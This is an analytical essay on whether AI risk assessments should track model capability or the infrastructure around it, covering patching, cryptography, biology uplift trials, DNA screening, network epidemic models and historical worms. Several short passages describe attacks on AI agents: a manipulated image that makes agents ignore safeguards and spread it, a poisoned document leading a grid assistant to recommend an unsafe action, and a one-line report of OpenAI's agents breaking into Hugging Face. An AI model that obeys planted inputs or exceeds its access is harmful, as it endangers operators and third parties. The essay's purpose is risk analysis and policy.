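A defence is ready in time if it takes less time to build than the buffer lasts. Toner wants to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, and testers can bring its start forward by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed the ability coming.

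Toner does not promise that this will work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, on top of economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances", she writes. A new technique could also make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no buffer.

The buffer seems to have shortened. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its estimate from late 2024, based on a different method, was about a year. Both figures describe general ability, and an open-weight model that does well on public benchmarks can still be further behind in a specialised skill. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. But if the three-month figure held for cyber skills, an open-weight match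 for Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, could be expected in early December.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warns that agents can now conduct long cyber operations by abusing open-weight models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no such reason, also put the lag at a few months at most.

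### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

To defend software, somebody has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the software's maker in private. The maker then writes, tests and releases a fix, called a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The danger often rises when the patch comes out, because attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and then attack anyone who has not updated.

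Finding serious software flaws used to be the slow step because few people had the skill. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that defenders had more flaws than they could handle and that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities". That month The Hacker News (2026) reported that AI had found five exploitable flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and ten in Apple's Safari browser, among others. It also reported that criminals were using AI to exploit weaknesses sooner after finding them.

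The autumn figures support this. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. By mid-November, the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year across all software had reached 100,000, or more than 300 a day.

Most of these flaws were in the software before anyone found them, so a higher count does not mean that software has become worse. Attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of the 100,000, or about one in 73, though that figure leaves out any attack that nobody noticed. If a hospital could predict which flaws attackers would use, it could safely postpone fixing almost all the others, but in practice it has to guess.

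OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how much work a single fix can involve. Calif, a security company, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while OpenAI, Cloudflare and others prepared protections that would be ready when the flaw became public. The effort took about two months. Another security company, Wiz, had found the same flaw independently. If two honest teams can find a flaw at around the same time, a criminal group may find it too, so keeping it secret for two months was risky, even though it seems to have worked.

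Cloudflare's role gives the infrastructure view some support. It handles traffic for a large number of websites and can block a known attack before it reaches them, even if their owners have not installed the patch. A few companies in that position can help protect thousands of slower ones sooner. They can do much less for a scanner or a pump controller on a hospital's internal network.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

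In November 2026, a series of outages hit airlines, workplaces and online banking in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) linked the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, gave the same explanation. A security executive told The Straits Times that an emergency patch can go into the core of a system within hours, without full testing, and that it changes components that everything else depends on.

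The causes were still unclear when these reports came out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing indicated the outages were related. Banks also have a reason to blame patching, since breaking systems while fixing them looks better than having managed them badly. One resilience adviser blamed banks and other companies for using AI for short-term efficiency and cost savings, which had built up a "technical deficit". Both explanations could be true, since a hasty patch is most likely to break systems with hidden weaknesses.

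Suppose, using invented numbers, that another week of testing lowers the chance that a bank's patch causes an outage from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, that an outage costs $1 million, and that a break-in costs $5 million. The extra week then saves an average of $15,000 in outages, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.3 per cent. When criminals needed months to exploit a new flaw, the chance was often lower than that. AI has shortened that time, so more banks will be right to install patches early, and some of their systems will fail as a result.

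Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers because it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. She may well be right in the long run. Software makers can search their products with the best models before selling them, so customers should receive fewer flaws, but software already in use remains a problem.

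In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking for a worldwide surge in cyber defence. They wrote that AI gives defenders new ways to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories listed in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* include banks, card networks and dozens of security firms, but no hospitals, schools or power companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the organisations most at risk.

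In October OpenAI followed the letter with a blueprint for governments, which describes the defenders' advantage as "meaningful but potentially temporary". OpenAI wants governments to require everyone from model developers to ordinary users to secure the systems they control. The blueprint also lists old problems that AI did not create, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had been blunter about the timing. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

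OpenAI is building what it calls a Defense Factory, an automated operation that continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws in its own systems. A small hospital can't do that the way a company with hundreds of engineers can. Many organisations take longer to install a patch than open-weight models take to catch up, so the buffer ends before their defences are in place.

### A cipher that takes years to replace

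A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A browser and a bank's computer start with no shared secret, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on a key over an open line. This method relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. A patch can correct a programming mistake in the software, but if the mathematics is weaker than people believed, users have to replace the method itself.

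In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature method. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

By December, AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the 5th, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had discovered them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other government offices had also found no "immediate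 and widespread threat", but had told industry to upgrade quickly.

Neither statement identifies the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected guesses from people who may or may not have inside knowledge. The head of Cloudflare, who said the company had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of public-key cryptography on the web are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard that one widely used method was "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it is faster than its designers intended, even if the attack is still too slow to use. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

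The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to the two companies, it does not share the newly discovered weaknesses. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first standards for it in 2024, so alternatives are now available.

Changing over takes years. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old method, including in products it bought and programs whose authors left long ago. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, so a bank cannot drop the old one until nearly all its customers' phones and computers support the replacement. Some equipment has the old method built in and cannot be updated, so the owner has to replace it. The systems that confirm websites' identities also need new certificates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*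 (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice covers most of this work, starting with an inventory.

Replacing a weak defence can take years. In 2005 Chinese researchers found a weakness in SHA-1, a method that helped prove a website was genuine. The main browsers kept accepting it for new and existing websites for years, and rejected it in 2017. Current deadlines are shorter, but still long compared with the time between generations of AI models.

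| Who is changing over | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |

Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are young companies with skilled staff and few old machines, need months. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment will find it much harder.

In the meantime, the companies are trying to slow the spread of the capability by strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research and could make the same discoveries. The buffer is more fragile for a discovery than for a model. An attacker who wants Astra's abilities needs a model of that quality, but a mathematical method can fit into a short paper, and one leak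 could give it to people who have no advanced AI.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Everyone else has to decide what to replace first without knowing which methods are weak. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning that went into correcting how computers stored dates before the year 2000. A rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and could bring down important systems, as hurried patches may have done in November.

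The new methods may not be permanent either. In the same week as the NSA's advice, Anthropic had published papers about the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto connects the two, although the joint statement makes clear that the secret findings are unrelated to the papers. Anthropic sees no practical way to break the standards, but it is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. NIST remains confident. If Anthropic's doubts are justified, an organisation could finish one expensive replacement and have to begin another. Security specialists therefore recommend crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their owners can replace any cipher that fails without much disruption.

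### Between a model's answer and a biological weapon

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles to a biological weapon are physical: obtaining the materials, mastering the laboratory work, producing enough of the pathogen and spreading it. A language model can advise on each step, but it cannot carry them out.

Tests that involve no laboratory work suggest that models give novices a good deal of useful advice. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without on biology problems that could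 be solved at a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a different result from a trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their analysis plan beforehand.

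| Result | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row amounts to four people against five, so AI made no visible difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

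This is the best evidence that laboratory work is itself a barrier, because the same generation of models had seemed much more helpful in written tests. A written protocol does not show a beginner what healthy cells look like or why an experiment keeps failing. The evidence also counts against any capability index that relies on written tests alone.

The trial could not show that AI is harmless. So few people finished the sequence that the trial would probably have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, compared with five in the other group, the difference could still have been due to chance. The researchers did not ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, acquire restricted materials or spread anything. They also studied novices working for a few weeks, whereas a real group might include a trained biologist and keep trying for a year.

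The results also went out of date quickly. Active Site finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. That delay is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag. A model as capable as the one tested can therefore be available to everyone before the results of a careful trial are published, which leaves no time to use the findings. Quick tests on paper give results in time but seem to exaggerate the danger. Developers need both, and they have good reason to act on the paper tests until trial results are available.

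### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories usually order the DNA they need from companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague, so it doesn't depend on AI developers being careful. Toner lists stronger screening among the defences governments could build during the buffer.

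The existing barrier, which many people count on, has large gaps. In 2024 researchers including Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test they had run with the FBI's approval. They sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which were harmless on their own, and 36 suppliers shipped them. An average across the industry would understate the problem, because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier.

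AI can also weaken the screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, most of them toxins. The versions existed only on computers, and none of the proteins were made. They were meant to keep their function while looking unfamiliar to screening software, and some programs missed many of them. The researchers privately told the software's makers, most of whom updated their products. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to keep their function.

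The episode resembles the repair of the PHP flaw. A new capability created a way past a defence, friendly researchers found it first, and the defenders fixed most of the problem before the public knew. Updating a few screening programs is also much easier than updating thousands of hospitals. But the 3 per cent that still gets through matters more than it would in a spam filter, and the update helps only if suppliers screen their orders.

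American policy has been slow to close that gap. Rules under President Biden's executive order on AI required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but other buyers could still use suppliers that don't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Toner also recommends vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks, but these take years of funding and work, longer than writing rules.

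### Why a barrier held the last time

The cryptographic findings are the strongest evidence in these two fields for using capability as the trigger. An inspector who surveyed the internet's defences in early 2026 would have judged the affected methods sound. Only tests of what the new models could do showed that these methods were weaker than anyone had publicly said. Screening programs also looked adequate until somebody used AI to attack them with altered proteins. A survey of defences assumes a certain level of attack, so it goes out of date when attackers improve.

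The evidence on patching supports indexing risk assessments to infrastructure. Everyone who runs PHP faced the same flaw and the same models, and their risk differed mainly by how quickly they installed the fix and which services protected their websites. A regulator deciding where to send money or inspectors would learn much more from how long each hospital takes to update than from another test of Sol or Astra. The Active Site trial also supports indexing to infrastructure, but only for the models it tested.

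Whether a barrier will hold against the next generation of models depends on the kind of barrier. Those that rest on a shortage of skill weaken as models improve, because AI supplies the skill. Few people could find serious flaws in browsers, but that barrier has already largely gone. The difficulty of laboratory work, where few novices can keep cells alive, was still a barrier in the summer of 2025. But Astra now beats most experts at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and a model that can watch a beginner's work through a camera might teach much of what a written protocol leaves out.

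Some defences don't depend on an attacker's ignorance, such as a supplier refusing to ship DNA to unknown customers or a hospital keeping its pumps off the internet. A more capable model may help someone look for a way around these barriers, but its knowledge alone doesn't remove them. They fail when people stop maintaining them or never build them properly, as the 36 shipments showed, and their owners can test them without waiting for a new model.

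A developer that cites an outside barrier as a reason to release a model should therefore say whether that barrier is a lack of skill or a physical check. If it is a lack of skill, the developer needs a new trial or a wide margin of safety, because evidence from an older model is not enough. If it is a physical check, the developer needs recent evidence that the check works. For biological weapons, neither requirement is easy to meet at present, and the slower defences will take longer to build than any buffer now expected will last. That is a strong reason to keep strict safeguards in the models. For cyberattacks, holding a model back gains a few months at best, and those months help only if hospitals, banks and water companies use them to install the fixes they already have.

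## Interconnected systems: does the risk lie in the network?

Hospitals, banks and water companies depend on one another and on many of the same suppliers, so a failure in one organisation can hurt others that installed every fix on time. Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, which tells them little about such failures. One of the better arguments for indexing risk assessments to infrastructure is that an assessor who looks only at the model will miss dangers that arise between systems.

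In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Either program might have passed a test on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode and reports a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model was asked ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, and a tester who checked a single rewrite might have accepted that loss. Newer models would probably lose less at each step, but small losses still add up in a long enough chain.

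### When an infection persists

Researchers who study epidemics have a standard model of how much connections matter. It represents computers, people or AI agents as nodes and the contacts between them as links. An infected node passes the infection along each link at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ, after which it can catch the infection again. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, gives the condition for the infection to persist:

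β/γ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here k is the number of links a node has, ⟨k⟩ is its average over all nodes, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Squaring gives extra weight to hubs, the nodes with many links. An infection reaches a hub sooner because more links lead there, and the hub then passes it to more nodes.

The table compares two networks with the same average number of links.

| | Even network | Hub network |
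|---|---|---|
| Links per node | 4 for every node | 3 for 99% of nodes, 103 for 1% |
| Average, ⟨k⟩ | 4 | 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 103 = 4 |
| Average square, ⟨k²⟩ | 16 | 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10,609 = 115 |
| Limit for β/γ | 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 | 4 ÷ 115 ≈ 0.035 |

An AI agent that copies itself with a β/γ of 0.1 would die out in the even network but persist in the hub network. Testing the agent, or surveying only the average number of links, would give the same result for both networks.

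In the hub network, the model predicts that the agent would persist without taking over. It would occupy about 7 per cent of all nodes at any time, but about 70 per cent of the hubs. Making the hubs immune would raise the limit for the remaining nodes to about 0.4, and the agent would die out. Protecting the same number of ordinary nodes would make almost no difference.

Capability still matters in this formula, because β depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's defences. Defenders can raise γ by noticing and removing infections faster. A small improvement in capability can matter a great deal in a network that is already close to the limit above which infections persist. In the even network, raising β/γ from 0.24 to 0.3 would take the long-run share of infected nodes from zero to about 17 per cent, whereas doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 would leave the share at zero.

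The model simplifies by assuming that nodes never become immune, links form at random, every link transmits the infection equally well, and all nodes with the same number of links behave alike. It also averages over the network's connections, as if nodes swapped partners much faster than the infection spread. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a fairly even network with six links per node and found a limit of 0.164, close to the predicted 0.167.

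The ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ condition fits real networks with hubs less well. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that hub networks resist viruses better when a node's neighbours also link to each other and when the number of links a node has is correlated with the number its neighbours have, as on the internet. A more exact version of the condition replaces ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ with 1/Λ₁, where Λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which nodes link to which. To use it, an assessor would need a complete map of the network.

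Allowing for immunity changes the result less. If a computer can't catch the infection again once its owner has removed it, an outbreak can become large only if the chance of passing the infection along a link exceeds ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). This limit is about 0.33 in the even network and 0.036 in the hub network. The exact limits are therefore unreliable as forecasts, but hubs still have a large effect when immunity is included.

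### Two worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released one from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*, estimates that within 24 hours it hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that university experts had removed it from most sites within two days. It wasted computing and staff time but did no permanent damage.

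The network let the Morris worm reach a tenth of the internet, but the worm's design kept the harm small. GAO concluded that with a few changes, the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information. An assessor who knew only the network could not have predicted how much harm the worm would do.

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 was much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. Microsoft had released a patch the previous July, but many owners had not installed it. Slammer flooded networks with copies of itself, which led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections, even though it carried no instructions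 to destroy anything.

Slammer chose internet addresses at random, so almost any infected machine could try to reach any other, and the formula with hubs describes its spread poorly. The Code Red worm of 2001, which also searched at random, is a better comparison. The number of machines infected by Code Red took about 37 minutes to double, some 260 times as long as for Slammer, because Code Red had to wait for replies from the machines it contacted. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply. Code Red infected over 359,000 machines, nearly five times the known total for Slammer, probably because more machines had the flaw it used.

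The worm's design therefore determined how fast the attack spread, while the number of unprotected machines limited its size. The speed left people no time to react. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. A survey of defences in 2002 might have judged an hour's response quite good, but that judgement no longer held once a worm could do most of its spreading in ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

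### Disconnecting the spammers

The McColo case is closer to an experiment because the connections changed while the tools stayed the same. McColo was a Californian company that rented out internet servers, including to criminals who used them to control botnets (large groups of infected computers operated remotely). On 11 November 2008, the two companies that linked McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, reports that this separated six major botnets from their controllers and that, by some accounts, global spam fell to as little as a third of its earlier volume.

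The computers in the botnets were still infected and could still send spam, but they received no commands. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, reported that they started sending spam again when McColo regained a connection. That connection lasted only a few hours before another network company withdrew it. Because the spam resumed with the connection, the earlier fall is very unlikely to have been a coincidence.

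Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus measured about 60 per cent and thought the lowest figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton confirmed a clear drop in spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but found that blocklists then caught a smaller share of the remaining spam.

The benefit did not last everywhere. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) tracked the mail arriving at several sites. At a company in Tokyo, spam fell by roughly half and was still low more than four months later. At a site on a research network, it had almost returned to its old level by April 2009. Srizbi, the biggest botnet, sent 30 to 45 per cent of the Tokyo company's spam in the spring and summer of 2008 but only 2 to 8 per cent in early 2009. Mori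 and colleagues think the spammers switched to other botnets. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that total spam recovered, although it had fallen in 87 per cent of the regions that sent it.

The McColo shutdown is strong evidence that removing a hub can prevent a lot of harm without making anyone's tools weaker. But it worked because the spammers had put their control servers in one place, and even then they could rebuild elsewhere. Attackers whose AI agents work without central orders might not have a hub to disconnect.

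### One faulty update

In July 2024 a failure hit computers around the world without spreading from one to another. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an inadequately tested update, and a logic error in it crashed their Windows computers. Noam (2025), in *Into the next generation of digital protection*, reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,000 flights over five days, lost $500 million, and had to reset over 40,000 servers by hand.

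Every computer got the fault directly from CrowdStrike, so the epidemic model does not apply here. The harm depended on how many organisations used the same supplier and how quickly each could recover. Delta suffered more than its competitors from the same update, so recovery speed made a large difference.

No attacker was involved, and no test of an AI model's capability would have revealed the risk, which makes this a very clear case for looking at infrastructure. But as with the Mars lander, correcting one component would have prevented the failure.

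### Many firms, few models

AI may create the same kind of dependence, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan worried about thousands of products running on a few models. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the worry that we lose the benefits of having several decision-makers because their mistakes no longer cancel out.

A simple formula shows how large the loss can be. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

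N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with groups of AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone. More agents would hardly help, because at this correlation even a thousand of them are worth fewer than 1.5.

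Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so using a mix of them may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In a group of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another group, of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

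This also weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a judge, it overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

They then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and independent human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. But if all 20 firms had used the same model and job description, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75 per cent.

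*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such measurements depend on the analyst's choices. Two models can agree because a question has a tempting wrong answer that fools almost everybody, but an analyst who uses random guessing as the baseline will count this as evidence of monoculture. With other baselines, or other sets of models and questions, the estimated monoculture can "virtually disappear".

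This is a serious criticism of claims that AI models are unusually alike, but it matters less to a hospital that wants a second model as a backup. The hospital needs to know how often both models will be wrong together, because a shared mistake does the same damage whether it comes from similar training or a hard question.

### Agents that deal with one another

AI agents increasingly exchange messages, trade and delegate work to each other. Hammond and colleagues sort the resulting failures by the agents' goals and by how people want them to behave. Agents with a common goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. All of these failures can happen without any agent malfunctioning. Hammond and colleagues object that developers still test their systems "in isolation".

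In a study by Vallinder and Hughes, groups of agents played a repeated game in which cooperation benefited the group, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, while groups on GPT-4 began at about 70 per cent and declined. Groups on Google's Gemini often fell below 60 per cent. The models had similar capabilities, so a capability score would not have predicted the difference. The study used 2024 models, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

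In another study, Gu and colleagues found that a single manipulated image could make an agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on to other agents during ordinary exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of rounds needed to compromise all of them grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, for instance, it takes 20 rounds to reach a million and only one more to reach two million. A developer could find the weakness by testing one agent, but would not learn how far the infection could spread.

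In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a failure in one company's tests harmed another company through the connections between their systems.

### AI in power grids and water systems

Critical infrastructure covers services such as electricity, water, transport and health care, whose loss would quickly endanger people. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cyber threat they still struggle with.

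AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable the AI tools that engineers rely on to restore power. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some of the staff who could have stepped in.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, gives an example set in an electricity grid. An operator buys an AI assistant that reads manuals, fault reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired engineer accepts it, and the action puts stress on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other automated tools reuse the same false information and delay the repair.

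Thapa and colleagues add that failures can take hours to spread through physical equipment, which gives operators time to respond, but that failures spreading through automated decisions may leave much less time. In the epidemic model, AI could raise the rate of spread (β) while the recovery rate (γ) still depends on how fast people can work.

Nobody knows how often anything like this happens. The review sorted 226 sources into overlapping topics; 157 sources covered new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 covered failures spreading between systems. These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each problem, not how common it is. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spreading failures sparse, partly because such failures are hard to observe. For now, the best evidence that connections can turn a small fault into a large one comes from cases like Slammer and CrowdStrike,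 which did not involve advanced AI.

Noam recommends spare facilities and a mix of suppliers, which companies such as Netflix already use for cloud services. A second supplier protects well against the failure of the first one's servers, but less well against a bad decision by an AI model, since Kim and colleagues found that the best models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

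### Connections that nobody designed

Supporters of a capability index can reply that the network is partly a product of capability. People give an AI system access to email, files, payments and suppliers' systems only when it is capable enough to do something useful with them. A capable agent may then find and use services that its owner never thought about. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI systems to be larger because software is easy to copy, faster because it acts quickly, and denser because general-purpose agents can deal with many other systems.

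They also expect agents to change the network as they work. An agent may choose other agents over people because the agents answer faster or cost less, and a popular agent can become a hub without anybody planning it. In one harmless case, bots that were meant to enrich an online forum talked to each other and sidelined its human members.

Suppose, in an epidemic model with invented numbers, that better AI models double an infection's transmission rate and also lead companies to double the number of links at each node.

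| Change to the even network | β/γ | Links per node | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 | Dies out |
| Transmission doubles | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | Dies out |
| Links double | 0.1 | 8 | 0.125 | Dies out |
| Both double | 0.2 | 8 | 0.125 | Persists |

An assessor who tested only the new model would compare 0.2 with the old limit of 0.25, and one who examined only the new links would compare the old agent's 0.1 with the new limit of 0.125. Neither would see any danger, because each would miss the combined effect of a single improvement in the models.

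Kim and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, their users' errors will also become more alike as capability improves, even when those users have no contact and buy from different companies.

The reply is right that interconnection is not fully separate from model capability, but network risk does not depend on capability alone. The Slammer worm and the CrowdStrike outage needed no AI. Unless an agent breaks in, somebody has to give it access, and a bank can refuse to let even the most capable model make payments. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage already takes such access into account.

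Most links between a model and other systems appear after release, when customers decide what to connect, so the developer cannot measure them in advance. But the developer can report that a new model is much better at using other systems. Banks and utilities can then check what their agents have access to and how many of their suppliers rely on the same model, much as bank regulators already consider how closely a bank is tied to others. Banks and utilities would have to repeat the check whenever they adopt a more capable agent, because the earlier results would no longer show what the agent can reach.

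## How an infrastructure-based assessment would work, and who would answer for it

Bank regulators score how closely each large bank is tied to the others, and the score helps decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. The EU's rules on chemical plants take account of what is nearby, and its law on online platforms imposes stricter duties on services with many users. Legislators and regulators designed all three without AI models in mind, though the platform law now covers at least part of ChatGPT. They show how a rule can use surroundings as a trigger, and who then has to measure them.

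### Scoring banks by their connections

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, wants a bank's score to reflect the damage its failure would do, regardless of how likely it is to fail. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same connections therefore get the same score.

Five categories count for 20 per cent each: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity and substitutability, which means how hard it would be for other firms to take over the bank's services. Each category has between one and four indicators. Interconnectedness, for instance, covers what the bank lends to other financial firms, what it owes them and the securities it has issued. For each indicator, supervisors calculate

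score = bank's amount ÷ total for a sample of large banks × 10,000

A bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. Supervisors average the scores within each category, giving two of the 13 indicators half weight, and then average the five categories. The table follows an example with invented figures that the Basel Committee published with the 2019 version of the rule, which had 12 indicators.

| Category | Bank's share of the total on each indicator | Category score |
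|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5% | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 3%, 1.25% and 2% | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 5%, 20% and 0.1% | 836.7, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 3.75%, 4% and 4% | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 0.75% and 0.5% | 62.5 |
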